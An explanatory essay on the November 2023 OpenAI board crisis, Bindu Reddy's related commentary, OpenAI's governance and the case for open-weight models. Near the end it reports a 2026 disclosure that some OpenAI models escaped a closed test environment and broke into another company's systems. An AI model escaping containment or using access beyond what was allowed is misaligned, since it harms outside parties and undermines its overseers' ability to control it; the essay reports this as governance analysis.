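# Bindu Reddy on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

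## Bindu Reddy and the five days at OpenAI

Bindu Reddy is the co-founder and chief executive of Abacus.AI, a software company in San Francisco, and comments frequently on artificial intelligence on the social network X. The board crisis began on 17 November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and by 22 November Altman had his job back and most of the remaining directors were leaving the board.

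Many onlookers saw these events as part of an existing quarrel in AI between effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc). EA is a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, and part of it gives priority to reducing catastrophic risk from AI. E/acc is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. "Doomer", a common term in this quarrel, is a dismissive name for someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People still dispute how much the quarrel had to do with Altman's dismissal.

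### Reddy and Abacus.AI

Reddy has spent her career in products, in jobs that would not have given her an inside view of OpenAI's board. According to Abacus.AI's *About Us* page, she was head of product for Google Apps from 2005 to 2009, in charge of Docs, Spreadsheets, Slides, Sites and Blogger. She later ran Post Intelligence, a start-up that used deep learning to advise social media influencers, which Uber bought in 2017. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, her group launched Amazon Personalize and Amazon Forecast, which let companies build their own deep-learning models. She founded Abacus.AI with Arvind Sundararajan, who had also co-founded Post Intelligence with her.

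Much of what Abacus.AI sells to individuals and small teams is access to other companies' models. For $10 a month, subscribers to *ChatLLM Teams* can use more than a hundred of them, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse and the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The product also includes agents that write software, make slides and videos or carry out office tasks. Abacus.AI advertises it as "More powerful and accessible than ChatGPT", so OpenAI is both a supplier and a competitor.

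DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM differ from the rest of that list because they are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. People often call such models open source, though the training data usually stays private. A company that resells GPT pays what OpenAI charges and loses the product if OpenAI cuts it off. With an open-weight model, it can run the model itself on rented machines or choose among hosts that compete on price, and the developer cannot take back what people have already downloaded. Good open models also give a reseller bargaining power when it buys access to closed ones. Abacus.AI therefore gains if open models improve and governments don't restrict them.

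Trouble at OpenAI could also help Abacus.AI by giving businesses that had built everything on GPT a good reason to want a second supplier, which a subscription to many models provides. That reason was strong over a weekend when OpenAI's staff might have walked out. But the gain was limited, because a collapse of OpenAI would also have taken away one of a reseller's main products. The size of Abacus.AI's commercial interest in 2023 is also hard to judge, because the models it now advertises by version number all came out later.

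Its investors include Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* that Schmidt called Altman "a hero of mine" on the day of the dismissal. Another investor is Khosla Ventures, which OpenAI (2019) listed among its own backers. So if money shaped Reddy's view of the crisis at all, it is not obvious in which direction.

### The post about India

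SuperX, an analytics service for X, counted about 192,000 followers for Reddy in the spring of 2026 and keeps a selection of her popular posts, none of which concerns the OpenAI crisis. Two later posts in the selection suggest that she wants AI to be widely available soon. In the one closest in date, about a month after the crisis, she invited anyone to help write a paper on large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), hoped for more than a thousand collaborators and promised to supply the computing power. In October 2024 she argued that AI should replace doctors, adding, "The sooner we can adopt AI in healthcare, the better".

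Reddy made her most pointed comments about regulation on 3 March 2024, two days after India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory to technology platforms. According to the text reproduced by Asia Financial, platforms needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Reddy's post began, "India just kissed its future goodbye!" She wrote that every company deploying a generative model now needed approval, even for "merely deploying a 7b open source model". A 7b model has seven billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card. She added that anyone who knew the Indian government knew what a drag this would be. The post drew about 1.5 million views.

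Reddy overstated the reach of the rule, which covered models that were unreliable or still being tested, not every generative model. On 4 March, the day after her post, the deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that startups did not. But the overstatement was easy to make in good faith. IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* explains that the ministry had not defined "untested", "significant" or "Indian Internet", and that the minister's remarks did not match the official text. Indian founders read the advisory much as Reddy did. Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India’s New AI Advisory* quotes the complaint from several startups that it "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and leaves the market to giant corporations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the advisory had "jolted the industry".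 On 15 March, after two weeks, the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer required permission.

Reddy had a fair point, but she exaggerated it. Her point was also narrower than accelerationism. She complained that prior approval is slow and would fall on people using small, freely available models. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk could agree with that, since a seven-billion-parameter model is not what worries them. Her complaint does show a strong dislike of letting a few officials decide who may deploy a model. In 2023, OpenAI had given six people a comparable power over its own models.

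### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The founders' group pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived, according to an OpenAI account that The Economist's *Non-profit motives* repeats. Donations did not cover the cost of computing, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the charity and sold stakes in it.

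OpenAI capped what investors could earn at 100 times their money for the first round, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity. OpenAI said at the time that investors and employees had signed agreements that the company's obligation to its Charter, the document that sets out the mission, came first even at the cost of "some or all of their financial stake". In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) quote a warning from the operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its share that investors would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

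The charity owned and controlled a holding company, which managed, as general partner, the partnership in which employees and outside investors held stakes. That partnership owned most of the subsidiary, and Microsoft owned a minority stake in it. The charity's board, usually called the nonprofit board, therefore governed the whole structure and could dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI's investors could not elect or remove its directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz describe the directors' duties as owed to the charity and its purposes, which means that the directors had no duty to protect the value of investors' shares. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could add or remove a member, and the board was, as The Economist put it, "answerable only to itself". The board also decided when OpenAI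 had achieved AGI. This affected Microsoft financially, because its licence covered only technology from before that point.

Six people held these powers on the morning of 17 November 2023.

| Director | Position | Staff or independent | On the new board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Staff | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Staff | No |
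| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Staff | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Independent | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Independent | No |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Independent | No |

The three independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. A majority of the six-member board was four, so they needed one of the three staff members to vote with them to remove anybody. In March 2019 the board had eight members, and the five from outside the company could have carried a vote alone. Departures had since reduced the board to equal numbers of outsiders and staff.

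### From 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI (2023) published the board's announcement on Friday 17 November. The board said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive immediately. Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job at the company.

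A few hours later, Brockman wrote to the staff, "Based on today's news, I quit." The headline of O'Brien (2023), *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, came from another message, in which Brockman described himself and Altman as "shocked and saddened". Several other senior people also resigned. Microsoft appeared to have had little warning, and its shares fell 1.7 per cent that day, a loss Robison put at nearly $47 billion of market value.

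The public record of the weekend consists largely of press reports from unnamed sources, and they are not entirely consistent. Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, collected them as they came in. On Saturday The New York Times reported that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new AI company to investors. Forbes reported that OpenAI's investors planned to threaten lawsuits, and to get Microsoft to withhold computing power, unless Altman came back. The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, but then wavered past a 5 p.m. deadline. By Saturday night OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was telling employees that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back.

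On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to negotiate. The board had replaced Altman with Murati two days earlier, but she was now among the executives urging the directors to take him back. Several of those executives also wanted the directors to resign. The directors refused and appointed a different interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

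The balance of power shifted decisively against the board on Monday 20 November. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, which gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go. Then 745 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. That left only the three independent directors supporting the decision.

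The letter had the support of 97 per cent of the staff, but many employees held equity, and OpenAI was exploring a share sale at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Their signatures were therefore not necessarily a judgment on Altman's conduct. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the letter "may have meant more" from people who did not stand to gain financially. The threat to resign worked regardless of motive, because the board had legal control of the company but needed employees to run it.

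The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again on the 22nd. Shear stepped aside and wrote on X that he was "deeply pleased by this result". The initial board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, an economist and former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the six to stay on, as Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* noted. Altman and Brockman had wanted the old directors out and mostly got their way, but neither regained his board seat at that stage.

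*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* contains the messages to staff in which Altman and Taylor set out the remaining terms. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Brockman returned to help run the company. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee" or a single customer. The charity also kept its powers over the company, and OpenAI did not finish rebuilding that structure until October 2025, as Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

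## Why the board fired Altman, and the blame on effective altruists

The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no example, so people had to guess what he had done. Within a day or so, many users of X were blaming effective altruism. Two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman had ties to the movement, which made it easy to conclude that they feared AI and wanted to slow OpenAI down.

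Reddy has no known posts about the directors' motives, ties or conduct, so the accusations below come from other people. They are consistent with her complaint about officials in India, but that does not show that she agreed with them.

### Fear of AI as the motive

Sutskever's involvement is the best reason to suspect that the board fired Altman over safety. He helped lead OpenAI's research on keeping very capable AI under human control, and on the day of the dismissal he defended the vote to employees as the board's duty to the mission. Reuters later reported that several researchers had written to the directors before the vote about an advance they thought could be dangerous.

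Neither point settles much. Directors who think their chief executive is misleading them can also call removing him a duty to the mission. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and even if the researchers did send a letter, it may not have changed anyone's vote.

Toner denied the safety motive when she resigned from the board at the end of November. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She had a strong reason to deny the safety story, which had already done her a good deal of harm. Her denial became more convincing in May 2024, when she gave details on the podcast *The TED AI Show*.

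Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her best-known example, reported in Hetzner's (2024) *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, was that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reported her accusation that he gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

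Some of these examples are more serious than others. A chief executive might fail to mention a product launch because he did not expect it to matter much, and few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. The fund is harder to excuse, since directors need to know about one another's interests. The allegation about safety processes is the most serious, and it makes a dispute over honesty harder to separate from a dispute over safety. The directors were responsible for OpenAI's mission of safe and beneficial AI, and they depended on Altman to tell them what precautions the company was taking. If he misled them about that, they could lose confidence in him without wanting OpenAI to move more slowly.

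Tong's *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster* reports that Toner described a "toxic atmosphere" and said that two executives' report of psychological abuse by Altman helped prompt the firing. The Washington Post had also reported that senior employees' complaints about Altman's behaviour were a major factor in the decision.

Sutskever appears to have started the process. Journalists reported that in early October 2023 he approached some other directors and recommended firing Altman, citing about 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. Several weeks of private discussion followed. More details emerged two years later, when Sutskever testified about the conflict. In a blog post on that testimony, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quotes a report in The Information about a memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent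 pattern of lying".

This is better evidence than Toner's podcast interview, because Sutskever prepared his case before the dismissal, when he had no public decision to defend. He later changed sides, and *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he "deeply regrets" his role. But he said this while the company was falling apart, and a person can regret helping to fire someone without thinking the accusations were false.

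Some of the complaints can be read more innocently. Altman has described his management of OpenAI as "dynamic." He might give someone a leadership role temporarily and later hire somebody else for it, and people familiar with the company said he moved computing power between teams with little warning. Executives who lost out could easily have felt deceived when Altman had only changed his mind. But that would not explain what Toner said about the fund or the safety processes.

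People who accept most of the allegations can still disagree about whether the allegations justified firing Altman. Many regard such behaviour as typical of chief executives. Mowshowitz quotes the reply that the public should demand better of Altman given what he thinks he is building. OpenAI had given its board unusual powers for much the same reason, so a standard of candour that would be too strict at an ordinary software company was defensible there.

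On this evidence, the directors acted mainly because they had stopped trusting Altman. Concern about AI probably made that loss of trust seem more urgent, especially to Sutskever. Little evidence supports the stronger claim that they fired him to hold back the technology.

### Two directors with ties to effective altruism

Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board* reports that Toner described herself as an effective altruist and worked in 2015 and 2016 at GiveWell, a charity that looks for the most cost-effective places to donate. She also worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement's causes. McCauley was on the board of the British arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that houses several of the movement's projects.

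Effective altruists had given OpenAI money and credibility in its early years and received a board seat in return. Toner joined the board in 2021, well after her time at GiveWell. By the autumn of 2023, the movement's reputation had worsened. In early November a jury convicted its most famous supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, of fraud, and people at OpenAI became embarrassed by the company's connection to the movement.

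In October, Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that praised the safety practices of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman objected to a director criticising OpenAI in print, and Toner apologised. According to accounts sympathetic to the directors, Altman then tried to use the paper to get her off the board.

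Altman had some reason to be annoyed, since most companies would be startled if one of their directors publicly praised a rival at their expense. But Toner was a policy researcher on the board of a charity, and assessing how AI companies behave was her job. The quarrel also gave her a personal stake in whether Altman stayed, which is a fair reason to treat her account with some caution. It suggests, though, that the dismissal had more to do with a struggle for control of the board than with a fear of AI.

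The main problem with blaming effective altruists is the vote count. Removing Altman took four votes, and Toner and McCauley had two. They also needed Sutskever, who had first made the case against Altman, and D'Angelo.

D'Angelo does not fit the theory well. On X that September, he recommended a post by the AI researcher Nora Belrose on how a pause in AI research could backfire. In October he wrote enthusiastically about helping small AI developers reach more customers. He did sit on the board of Asana, a software company co-founded by Dustin Moskovitz, one of effective altruism's biggest donors, but that is weak evidence that he belongs to the movement.

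The directors who voted to fire Altman had no votes to spare, so either Toner or McCauley could have saved him by refusing to go along. Their background was not enough to cause the firing on its own, but it may have been necessary if it made them more willing than most directors to put the mission ahead of the company's survival.

Toner put the mission first, to a degree that alarmed people. Fortune (2023) reported her view that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the mission". This was a fairly orthodox reading of the directors' duties to the charity, though critics saw it as fanatical.

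It was much weaker as a practical judgment. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued the same work without a charity in charge of them. It is hard to see how that would have helped humanity, whatever one thinks of effective altruism.

The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, made the broadest attack. Fortune quotes his complaint about the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", which he thought could have delayed the benefits of AI for the whole world. He had money at stake, and he assumed rather than showed that the directors' beliefs had led them to fire Altman. Khosla Ventures is also an investor in Reddy's company, but that doesn't mean she shared his opinion.

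Effective altruists disagreed about the firing. One wrote in the first days that if the board had thought Altman was taking OpenAI in an unsafe direction, it was right to act, and that it was good to see something other than shareholder value guiding AI development. Another answered that the directors had behaved unprofessionally and that their announcement came close to defamation. Others criticised the movement for backing Altman without good grounds to trust him, and the directors for then firing him without warning or a chance to reply. If the movement had planned to seize OpenAI, its members would presumably have agreed about the firing.

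### How the directors handled it

The charge of incompetence is much easier to support. OpenAI's employees made it in a letter that nearly all of them signed. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they told the board, as quoted by the Sun Journal. They also objected to how the directors had fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

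Staff had begun to leave before the letter. Efrati reported in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* that Sutskever told employees on the Sunday night that Altman would not be coming back, and dozens announced internally that they were quitting. Google and other rivals had spent the previous 48 hours trying to hire them. The resignations did not last, because Altman came back, but the directors should have realized from them how little support the board had.

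The directors held out anyway. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really leave. Meanwhile, venture capital investors were looking for legal ways to force them to reverse the decision. The board took this risk after its first interim chief executive and Sutskever had both gone over to the other side.

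Some of the secrecy beforehand made sense. If the directors believed Altman had misled people and tried to push Toner out, warning him would have given him time to organise against them. They may also have kept quiet afterwards to protect the executives who had complained, or to avoid a lawsuit.

But the case against Altman makes the directors' handling of it look worse. They had been talking for weeks, and Sutskever had given them a list of about 20 examples. They could have prepared a short account that protected their sources, briefed the senior staff and Microsoft, and chosen an interim leader who was sure to support them. Instead they asked the staff to accept the removal of a popular chief executive with only one vague sentence of explanation, and even Shear, whom they had appointed, wanted more.

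Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* noted that by late November, the conventional wisdom was that the board had overreached. Toner's examples might have made some employees hesitate if she had shared them on the first weekend, but she didn't make them public until six months later, when Altman was firmly back in charge and she no longer had a vote.

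## What the crisis showed about control of AI labs

People drew opposite lessons from the directors' defeat. Some concluded that a few members of a charity's board should never have had the power to wreck such an important company. Others thought the board had too little power, since it could not enforce its decision. Many businesses cared less about who ran OpenAI than about how much they depended on it, and open-weight models looked like a way to reduce that dependence.

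Reddy is also not known to have posted about how OpenAI should be governed, even during the later disputes over departing safety researchers, the restructuring and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The closest she came was her argument about India, where she said the government is slow, so requiring its approval for even a small open model would do great damage.

Applying this to OpenAI would also require assuming that a lab's board is like a government ministry, which is doubtful. A ministry can stop everyone in the country from deploying a model, while OpenAI's directors could only decide what happened to OpenAI's own models, and customers who disliked their decisions could go elsewhere.

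Reddy's other posts give little sign that she objects to concentrated private power in itself. In June 2024, according to the selection on SuperX, she praised X, which Musk controls, as a "free speech public square". That month she also wondered why Google was behind in language models when it had "1000x more resources, data and talent" than any start-up. In May 2024 she wrote that Apple had closed a deal with OpenAI because it "couldn't make it on its own". She didn't mention the risk of relying on a supplier that had nearly collapsed six months earlier. These posts are short and jokey, so they are weak evidence of her views on governance.

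Her company now makes open models as well as reselling them. *Abacus.AI Launches the Smaug Line of Open-Weight Models* (2026) announced three for business use.

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went much further than anything Reddy is known to have written. In a post on X on 17 November 2023, the day of the dismissal, he called for removing doomers and decentralising AI. Removing doomers would give the same power to other people, while decentralising AI would reduce that power and make any director's beliefs matter much less. Reddy's post about India partly resembles the call to decentralise, since she wanted people to be free to deploy open models, but she did not ask for anyone's removal.

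### Depending on one lab

Soon after the crisis, Doubleword, which sells software for running AI models, argued that businesses should have several suppliers, saying AI was "too early and too important to wed ourselves to a single vendor". It gave the example of AutogenAI, which switched to another provider during a 90-minute outage at OpenAI. The advice was sensible, though Doubleword stood to gain from it.

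Suppose an online shop uses OpenAI's model to answer 10,000 customer emails a day, and 95 per cent of the replies are good enough to send. If OpenAI's service stops for five days and the shop has no backup, 50,000 emails go unanswered. If the shop has an open-weight model ready on rented machines, and 88 per cent of that model's replies are good enough, it can still send 44,000 of the usual 47,500 good replies over those five days.

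That protection requires the shop to write and test a second set of instructions, retest them whenever its product changes, and have machines available at short notice. If it starts looking for an open model only after the outage begins, it may lose most of the five days anyway.

A second closed lab would protect the shop from a short outage about as well as an open model would. AutogenAI, for example, switched to another provider's service. Open weights help more if the closed labs all raise their prices or if a lab retires a model the shop relies on.

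The danger in November 2023 was also smaller than it looked. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's existing models, so it could probably have kept them running even if OpenAI's staff had left. Customers would have had more reason to worry about who would build future models.

An open-weight backup does not protect against harm from the model itself. Suppose the shop's model starts producing advice for customers to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. OpenAI can correct or withdraw its own model for every customer at once. With an open model, the shop can switch off its own copy, but nobody can recall the copies other people are running. The same is true of a model that turns out to be useful to criminals for breaking into computers, where the harm could be much greater.

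After the crisis, a reader of Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, raised a similar objection with its author, Nathan Lambert. The reader accepted that openness to outside audits was good for safety, but pointed out that safe behaviour "can be easily fine tuned away". Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, which anyone with the weights can do. Lambert replied that he was not an "open source absolutist" and mostly thought researchers had not explored the open approach enough. His answer was reasonable in 2023, but it is less reassuring now because the models people can download are far more capable.

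Funding is another weakness of the remedy. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but they cannot donate the hardware and energy needed to train a large model. Artzi suggests in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open developers may rely heavily on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If a closed lab failed, the shop would still have its backup model, but it might wait a long time for a better one.

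Open models do not necessarily weaken the big labs either. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman wrote that such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money. A lab can evidently protect its position by giving away a model good enough that investors see little point in funding a rival.

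OpenAI did not release an open language model at that time. Willison (2025) quotes Altman telling Reddit users in early 2025 that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. About two months later, Altman announced plans for an open model, which Fortune (2025) described as the company's first since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI released two open models that August. Advocates of open models could fairly count this as a success, though the 2022 email is a reason to doubt that a change of heart fully explains it.

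### The case that the board was too weak

OpenAI's directors were in a strong position by the standards of big technology companies. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) pointed out that they could dismiss Altman because he owned none of the company, whereas Meta cannot fire Mark Zuckerberg. Yet the directors lost to staff, investors and Microsoft within five days.

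Microsoft's position explains much of this. Coleman's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that OpenAI, a body committed to developing AI safely, had "handed off all of its work" to one of the world's largest companies. The directors might have been willing to let OpenAI collapse for the sake of the mission, but that was little threat to Microsoft, which could carry on without them.

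Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it got roughly what it wanted in two days. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNBC on the Monday that OpenAI's governance had to change. By Wednesday most of the old directors were leaving, and Nadella was "encouraged", according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back*.

Some people found this alarming whatever they thought of Altman. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote on 19 November that he felt "sick to his stomach" as investors pushed to reinstate Altman. OpenAI had publicly promised that its board would put humanity ahead of profit. If investors could reverse the board's most important decision over a weekend, that promise was much weaker than it had seemed.

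But the investors could not have defeated the board alone. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, puts more weight on the directors' failure to persuade executives and employees. The defeat is therefore stronger evidence about this board than about nonprofit boards in general.

The directors' lack of information was a more basic problem. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Toner said it was "totally impossible" for a board to work when it could not trust the chief executive, its main source of information. Hagey gives an example from the winter of 2022, when Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had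 tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

The directors could fire Altman, but they had no reliable way to check what he told them. It would have helped if the safety committee had reported to them directly, or if they had had their own small staff to investigate his claims. They could then have corrected a false statement when he made it, a much smaller step than firing him. Instead, their distrust grew until firing him seemed the only option.

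This somewhat weakens the complaint that the board was too powerful. Four people could remove Altman with very little explanation, which is uncomfortable, but taking that power away would have left nobody with both the duty to put the mission first and the authority to act on it. In a law article on AI company governance, Fan and Nguyen trace the conflict on the board and the later loss of safety researchers to OpenAI's combination of a charity and a business. An ordinary company would have avoided that conflict, but mainly because it would have had no one whose job was to object.

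### OpenAI's boards since the crisis

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman regained his seat on the board.

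Three other people joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had experience running large organisations, which the old board had badly lacked, but none of them was known for work on AI safety. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) warned that efforts to "strengthen governance" could remove what remained of OpenAI's nonprofit character. In April OpenAI also ended Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund, which had been one of Toner's complaints.

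Axios' warning seemed right for a while. When Murati resigned in September 2024, Altman was planning to drop OpenAI's nonprofit structure, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*. The final arrangement, in October 2025, was a compromise. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

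The Foundation therefore still has the power that mattered most in 2023, but it may find that power harder to use. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, and a charity's directors are unlikely to supervise a company's board strictly if they also sit on it.

In July 2026 OpenAI added bank executives, whose experience is more obviously useful for raising money than for judging dangerous models. But in September it appointed Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and had since worked on AI standards for the US government. In 2023 Christiano estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five, so OpenAI has not followed Srinivasan's advice about doomers.

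The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can vote on the Foundation's decisions, including whom it appoints to run the company, but not on the company's own decisions. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, which oversees safety practices across both organisations. The 2023 board had no such committee separate from the company's management. Christiano and Kolter still depend on OpenAI's staff to notice and report problems.

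An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how serious that dependence can be. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least one other company's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, called this the new structure's most significant test so far. The group says an OpenAI team noticed odd behaviour in May but did not understand what it meant. The group is a committed critic, but this part of its account fits Toner's complaint about information. Even a director who controlled every board vote could not have acted on a warning that staff had not recognised.

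Anthropic protects its board differently, or tries to. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock, Fortune reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The seven co-founders hold a single share that gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, so outside shareholders would find it very hard to overturn the board's decisions by voting. But OpenAI's investors had no votes at all in 2023, and Anthropic's employees are as free to resign as OpenAI's were.
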